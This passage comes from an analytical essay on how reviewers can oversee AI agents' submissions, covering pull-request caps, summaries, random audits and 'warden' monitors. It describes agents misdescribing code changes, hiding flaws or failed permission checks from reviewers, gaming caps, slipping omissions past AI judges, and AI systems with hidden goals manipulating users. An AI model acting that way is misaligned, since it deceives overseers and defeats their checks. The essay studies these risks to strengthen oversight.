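Apache DataFusion also advises contributors to split changes of 500 lines or more. This advice and the cap on open pull requests together limit how much one account can have under review, though only the cap is binding.

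The limit of three open pull requests seems to be a guess. MapServer, a mapping project, chose the same limit in July 2026. Lime (2026) supported it in *Limit open pull requests from users without write access* with the words "your guess is as good as mine".

Moving tests to contributors' accounts had the clearest effect. Tests had sometimes taken more than seven hours to start, and the move brought the time needed on the project's own account back to minutes. The rule is hard to get around because it puts the burden of testing on whoever makes the submission.

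The number of open pull requests was still climbing on 1 December. It might have climbed faster without the rules, but a cap per account wouldn't stop it, because three times as many new accounts can open three times as many pull requests. A contributor can also open a new pull request as soon as a maintainer closes an old one, so fast rejection partly undoes the cap. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* acknowledges that a limit in one project doesn't stop someone from sending changes to hundreds of projects.

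GitHub plans to automatically let contributors exceed the limit if, for instance, they have an old account or have already had a change accepted. An agent could meet the second condition by getting one trivial correction accepted.

Asking authors for clarity shortened some changes considerably. Lamb asked one author to read the long comments in the code and rewrite them in their own words, and the change shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164. Another went from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191, which made its effect much easier to see. Lamb picked these examples to illustrate success, so they don't show how often such requests work. But users have to understand a change before they can explain it in their own words, and a line limit doesn't require that, because an agent can meet it for them.

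DataFusion also ran into the problem with small changes, all of which would have passed a length limit. Different authors sent a series of patches to the code for nested queries, each adding a special case, and the patches introduced bugs that produced wrong results. The maintainers stopped accepting them and began a redesign.

In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), Lamb prioritizes users of the software, earlier contributors and established accounts, and concedes that this makes it harder for a new contributor to build a track record.

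### What a cap can cut out

A length limit can remove the very detail that would have exposed a fault. Take the report with twenty findings again, one of them a serious flaw, and a reviewer who goes on to the next finding with probability 0.9. Now limit the report to ten findings:

| Rule | Chance that she reaches the flaw if order and omissions are random | Chance if the sender hides it as well as the rule allows |
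|---|---|---|
| All twenty findings must appear | 44% | 14% |
| At most ten findings | 33% | 0% |
| At most ten, including any serious flaw | 65% | 39% |
| At most ten, with any serious flaw first | 100% | 100% |

By itself, the cap makes the results worse in both columns because it removes half of the findings, even though the reviewer is more likely to reach each one that remains. The cap helps an honest sender only if the sender keeps the flaw in the report more than about 67% of the time (0.439 / 0.651). An agent that has looked into its findings may manage that, but one that can't tell a serious flaw from a minor one won't. A dishonest sender can drop the flaw and truthfully say that there wasn't room for everything.

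The result in the last row doesn't depend on the cap, since she would also read the flaw first in a report with twenty findings. The last two rules both require someone to decide what counts as serious. If the sender decides, it can call the flaw minor. An operator can avoid this by listing in advance what must always appear, such as every failed test and every new permission, and by having software fill in those fields.

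Who defines the words matters just as much when the length limit is very tight. In the earlier example based on Bloedel and Segal's model, a rule allowing only two labels protects the reviewer if the labels must mean "good" and "bad", but not if the sender can call slightly bad items "acceptable".

Some work can't be short. At 500 lines per change, Collina's virtual file system would have needed 28 pull requests, submitted in at least ten rounds if only three could be open at a time. Reviewers would probably have read each piece more closely, but they couldn't have judged from any one piece how the file system affects the security of a whole program. DataFusion's guide suggests opening a large draft that shows how the pieces fit together, which is possible because drafts don't count towards the limit.

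A length cap is most useful when the reviewer accepts by default and the sender has been padding, provided that the sender doesn't choose what to leave out. If the reviewer rejects by default, a sender that wants acceptance already has a reason to be brief, so a cap changes little. A cap does the most harm when a fault shows up only in the details, as when an agent reports "two unrelated test failures" and leaves out the log showing that one of them was the permission check. The reviewer can limit this harm by keeping the right to ask for the full log, but she has to suspect a problem before she will ask.

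## Summaries, filters and reading assistants

A length limit usually lets the sender decide what to cut. The reviewer's employer can instead have someone else choose, such as a colleague or a second AI system that reads everything and passes on only part of it. Economists call this attention management, which means leaving things out so that the reader attends to what matters. A reader who gets everything can already skip whatever she likes, so it isn't obvious why this would ever help.

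### Why leaving things out can help

A reader with limited attention may skip the wrong things. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Attention Management*, study a summariser who wants the reader to decide well but doesn't bear the effort of reading. They prove that giving her everything is guaranteed to be best only when there is a single issue, such as whether a change is good or bad. She may then read too little, but she can't read about the wrong issue. With several issues, she may learn about one that takes little effort and neglect another that matters more for her decision.

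Three possible answers are enough to cause this problem. In a later model by Lipnowski and colleagues, the answer is −1, 0 or 1. Suppose it stands for whether a code change makes a program slower, has no effect on its speed or makes it faster, and that each is equally likely. The reviewer gives an estimate between −1 and 1 and loses the square of her error. Reading costs her $\kappa$ times the squared distance between her beliefs before and after, where a belief is a list of three probabilities. She bothers to tell two neighbouring messages apart only if

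$$(a - a')^2 \ge \kappa\,\lVert \nu - \nu' \rVert^2,$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are the estimates that the messages lead to, and $\nu$ and $\nu'$ the beliefs.

A full report makes her certain of the answer. "No effect" and "faster" lead to estimates of 0 and 1, and the squared distance between the two beliefs is 2. The condition becomes $1 \ge 2\kappa$, so she reads the whole report only if $\kappa$ is at most 1/2. The estimates for "slower" and "faster" are two apart, so she distinguishes them if $4 \ge 2\kappa$, which means $\kappa$ is at most 2. When $\kappa$ is between 1/2 and 2, a reviewer with the full report learns which way the speed may have changed but not whether it changed.

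The summariser can do better in two ways. Downplaying means reporting some of the slower and faster changes as having no effect. Exaggerating means reporting changes with no effect as slower or faster. The formulas give these results:

| $\kappa$ | Average squared error with a full report | Best rule for the summariser | Average squared error under that rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0 | Report everything | 0 |
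| 0.6 | 0.222 | Call 7% of slower and faster changes "no effect" | 0.045 |
| 1 | 0.222 | Call every change with no effect "faster" | 0.167 |
| 1.8 | 0.222 | Call 79% of changes with no effect "faster" and 21% "slower" | 0.205 |
| More than 2 | 0.667 | Nothing helps | 0.667 |

Downplaying works because a "no effect" label now leaves the reader 88% sure that there is no effect, instead of certain. Reaching 88% takes her less effort than reaching certainty, and her estimate is still 0, so the label becomes worth reading. She isn't deceived by any of the labels, because she knows the rule for assigning them.

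The summary benefits her employer, but not her. At a $\kappa$ of 1, her error and effort add up to 0.44 with the full report and 0.50 with the summary. She makes better decisions with the summary but works harder, much as Bloedel and Segal's reader does with a plain verdict. The summariser also has to know how hard she finds reading. Someone with a $\kappa$ of 0.4 would have read the full report without error, and a summary that merges "no effect" with "faster" raises her error to 0.167.

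In this model, the summary helps only if the reviewer can't open the full report, because otherwise she would go back to choosing for herself what to skip. That is awkward for oversight, because somebody needs the full text to check whether the summary is honest. An employer could give the full text only to whoever checks the summary, but then the reviewer couldn't follow up her own suspicions.

### Excluding evidence from juries

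Courts withhold information for a similar purpose. An American judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. The usual defence is that jurors misjudge such evidence. *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials* (Lester, Persico and Visschers, 2012) shows that exclusion can help even when jurors reason correctly, provided that following evidence takes effort.

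In their example, a juror has to decide whether a car was going faster than 50 miles per hour. Every speed from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and she loses 100 if her verdict is wrong. An easy piece of evidence takes an effort of 5 and shows whether the speed was below 20. A hard piece takes 35 and shows whether it was between 10 and 50.

If she studies only the easy evidence, she is wrong 30% of the time, and her average loss, including effort, is 35. If she studies only the hard evidence, she is wrong 10% of the time, but her average loss is 45. Studying both would prevent all mistakes, but her average loss would be 40. She therefore studies only the easy evidence. If the judge excludes it, she studies the hard evidence, because her average loss would be 50 if she decided without any evidence.

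The same arithmetic shows how easily exclusion can backfire:

| Effort of the hard evidence | Wrong verdicts if the judge admits everything | Wrong verdicts if the judge excludes the easy evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0% | 10% |
| 35 | 30% | 10% |
| 45 | 30% | 50% |

In code review, an agent's test results might be the easy evidence and the code itself the hard evidence. Withholding the test results might lead the reviewer to read the code, or to decide without reading anything.

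Making the easy evidence more informative can also lead to worse verdicts. If the easy evidence revealed only whether the speed was below 10, the juror would study both pieces of evidence and never be wrong. A reviewer who gets a better summary may likewise stop reading the work itself.

Lester and colleagues prove that excluding evidence can't help when each piece makes the others more useful and no harder to study. In general, whether to exclude a piece depends on everything else the juror could look at, so they favour letting the judge decide rather than setting fixed rules. That argument applies to summaries only if someone as impartial as the judge writes them.

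### Who writes the summary

The sender often knows best what it did and where it had doubts, but it gains if the overseer accepts the work. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' descriptions of 23,247 code changes with the code. An automatic score showed a clear mismatch in 1.7%. The researchers also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. In 45.4% of these, the agent claimed changes that weren't in the code, and in 22.0% it understated how much had changed.

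Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the changes with clearly mismatched descriptions and 80.0% of the others, so the mismatched descriptions don't seem to have helped the agents. But many of them were probably placeholders for unfinished work, which maintainers would have rejected anyway. The mismatch score relies on rough signs, such as whether a description that mentions tests comes with any changed test files, so it could easily miss a description that leaves out one dangerous line of code.

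*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions generally fit the code. According to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), agents are better than people at describing the individual steps of a change but worse at summarising the whole. A reviewer with little time depends mostly on that summary.

Company managers face a similar temptation when they summarise their own results. Cardinaels, Hollander and White (2019), in *Automatic summarization of earnings releases*, compared managers' summaries with those produced by algorithms that select sentences from the original text. The algorithms' summaries were generally less positive, often without losing relevant information. For the retailer Target, 35% of readers said the managers' summary lacked important information about a credit-card breach or the struggling Canadian business, compared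 with 19% for an algorithm's summary. In an experiment, investors who read an automatic summary valued the company lower than those who read the managers' summary.

A sender could also word a text to influence which sentences the algorithm selects. This algorithm tends to select sentences that resemble the rest of the text. It selected a sentence about a 5.4% fall in Target's sales, but dropped it when the researchers deleted words such as "sales" from the rest of the release. A company that knew this could try to keep bad news out of the summary by mentioning it only once, in words it uses nowhere else.

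Summarisers leave things out even when they have no incentive to. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians checked AI-written summaries of 25 hospital stays for omissions, and both confirmed at least one clinically meaningful omission in 24 of them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI systems that write up medical consultations, in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

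Notes written by people aren't a safe standard either. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinicians' notes and found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every note. Missing facts were the most common discrepancy in the larger set, but some notes also turned a doctor's guess into a definite diagnosis. A summary can therefore lose a warning, or the doubt attached to a claim, without anyone intending to hide it.

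The reviewer's own assistant has no incentive to favour acceptance unless its training creates one. This could happen if its developer rewards summaries that reviewers like, since reassuring ones are pleasant to read. The assistant also has access only to what the sender provides. A third party, such as an auditing firm, can test its summaries more thoroughly because it serves many projects, but it knows less about what matters in each one. If the sender chooses and pays the firm, the firm also has a reason to please the sender.

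### Checking summaries at random

An employer can make the sender's own summary more reliable by comparing some summaries with the full text, chosen at random. Suppose that hiding a flaw is worth 1 to the sender if nobody notices, and that an honest summary is worth 0 because the reviewer would reject the item. The employer checks a share $r$ of the summaries, a check reveals a hidden flaw with probability $d$, and a sender caught hiding one loses $L$. Hiding then doesn't pay if

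$$L \ge \frac{1 - rd}{rd}.$$

If the employer checks 10% of summaries and a check finds 80% of hidden flaws, a sender that hides a flaw gets caught 8% of the time, and the penalty has to be at least 11.5. A sender that hid flaws in 30 summaries would have only about an 8% chance of never being caught.

How many errors a check finds depends on who does the checking. Fox and colleagues tested AI judges on medical notes with one known error each. When the error was an addition or alteration, the judges scored the note below the correct version 79% to 94% of the time. When a fact was missing, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would achieve 50%. Physicians in another study noticed omissions about as often as other errors, so this weakness seems to be mainly a problem with AI judges.

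The judges probably did badly because an omission leaves no text to object to. They improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The version that found the most omissions flagged 37% of the notes with a missing fact and 6% of the complete ones. With detection this poor, the penalty has to be much larger:

| Share of summaries checked | Penalty needed if a check finds 80% of hidden flaws | Penalty needed if it finds 37% |
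|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 | 53 |
| 10% | 11.5 | 26 |
| 25% | 4 | 9.8 |

False alarms would lead to penalties for honest senders, so a person should confirm an omission before the penalty applies. In many cases, ordinary software could also produce the list of facts. For a code change, it can list every failed test, new permission and changed file, so the checker only has to look for each one in the summary.

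Because an AI agent doesn't pay fines, its operator could instead refuse its next dozen submissions, but this works only if the agent's behaviour responds to losing future work. Alternatively, the operator could subtract the penalty from the agent's reward in training, but training also rewards the omissions that the checker misses. In Fox and colleagues' tests, both improved methods failed when the note restated the missing fact under another heading. An agent trained against such a checker might learn to leave a failed test out of the list of results and mention it in passing elsewhere.

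A reviewer who trusts the summaries has little reason to make these checks herself, so her employer has to require them. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) describes how easier checking can lead a sender to make public information less precise when each member of a large audience decides whether to check. A fixed rate of random checks should be less open to this response, because the sender can't lower the rate by giving less precise information.

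In theory, random checking can reveal even information that nobody checked. Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, give the example of a firm that can test a job applicant in either maths or coding. The applicant wants his total score across the two to look as high as possible. The firm asks him what share of his total comes from maths, then tests maths with that probability.

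Suppose his true scores are 0.6 in maths and 0.2 in coding. If he honestly reports 75%, either test lets the firm work out the other score. If he claims 50%, the firm infers a total of 1.2 after a maths test and 0.4 after a coding test. The average is

$$0.5 \times 1.2 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.8,$$

which is his true total, so lying gains him nothing on average.

This requires an applicant who knows his scores and a test that measures them exactly. Carroll and Egorov also prove that it fails when looking good in one respect becomes more valuable the better he looks in the other. A code change that is useless unless it is both correct and secure seems closer to that case. In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020) found that laboratory outcomes differed significantly depending on whether the sender or the receiver chose what to check.

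### Warnings and two-sided explanations

An assistant can also comment on the sender's case while the reviewer considers it. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, had 120 people talk with an AI system before making decisions such as whom to hire or which files a coding agent could open. In half the conversations, the AI system had a hidden goal, such as getting access to the user's whole home directory. For some participants, a second, weaker AI model, the warden, read the conversation and sent them private advice.

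The AI system achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The reduction was 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the four tasks and 19 points in hiring, where it could be due to chance. Honest AI systems also became less successful, by 8.6 points on average. In the hiring task, for example, the warden sometimes treated an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths as manipulation.

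Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how common manipulation is. If a manipulated decision does as much harm as a good decision spoiled by a false warning, the warden is worth having when more than about 20% of the AI systems have hidden goals:

$$\frac{8.6}{8.6 + 35.0} \approx 0.197.$$

If a manipulated decision does four times as much harm, as when the reviewer accepts a bad item in the earlier examples, about 6% is enough.

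Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which AI models took the user's place. The adversary succeeded 23 points less often when the simulated users got full explanations than when they got a bare warning. But these users followed the warden's advice more closely than real people did.

The experiment is better evidence about pressure in conversation than about overload. The researchers told the adversary to keep its messages to a few sentences, and they told the warden to look for tactics such as false urgency and guilt. They didn't test whether a warden would notice one missing fact in a forty-page report, and they didn't train the adversary to get past the warden.

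An assistant that argues both sides doesn't have to detect manipulation at all. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people eight hard science and maths problems with an AI system's answers, half of them wrong. The participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves, and they earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people. False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

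| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasons for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Reasons for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |
| The AI system's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |

One-sided reasons made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Reasons for and against led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with no explanation. A summary of the AI system's reasoning had a similar but smaller effect. With about 100 judgements of wrong answers per group, the gap between 58.0% and 46.9% could be due to chance. But the result fits the debate experiments by Carro and colleagues, where reading both sides also helped.

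Even when they saw both sides, people accepted nearly half of the wrong answers and rejected a third of the right ones. If 95% of the answers had been right and people had behaved the same way, they would have done better by accepting every answer, even with a penalty for accepting a wrong answer four times as large as the reward for accepting a right one. But they might have rejected fewer answers if mistakes had been rarer.

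People's opinions are a poor guide to which explanation to use. They rated the one-sided reasons helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other explanation, but they also made the most wrong acceptances when shown them. An employer who lets reviewers choose their assistant may end up with the most persuasive one.

### Who oversees the assistant?

The reviewer now depends on an assistant whose work she can't fully check, but the assistant's reliability is easier to test than that of the work under review. An operator can delete known facts from summaries, or plant flaws in the work, and count how many the assistant finds. If it finds all of 59 planted omissions, the operator can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of omissions like these. The result applies to every later review the assistant helps with, as long as the work stays similar.

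The planted omissions have to resemble real ones. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove a fact completely from a medical note, 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. A test with only clean deletions would therefore leave out many of the cases that are hardest for assistants.

The assistant doesn't have to be as capable as the sender, which makes relying on it less worrying. In Wachowiak and colleagues' simulations, the adversary succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as itself. A weak model may be easier for its operator to understand and less able to pursue aims of its own. But no assistant of this kind would be enough to deal with flaws that neither side of a debate can find.

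A second assistant helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If each independently misses 20% of flaws, 4% of flaws get past both, but two copies of the same model may miss nearly all the same flaws. An assistant built on the same model as the agent it checks may likewise miss the flaws that the agent misses.

Like the tests in the earlier example, a good assistant can lead the reviewer to stop reading, which leaves her exposed if the sender learns to get flaws past it. Earlier evaluations of the assistant would then no longer be good evidence that it works, so the operator has to keep testing it with newly planted flaws for as long as anyone relies on it.
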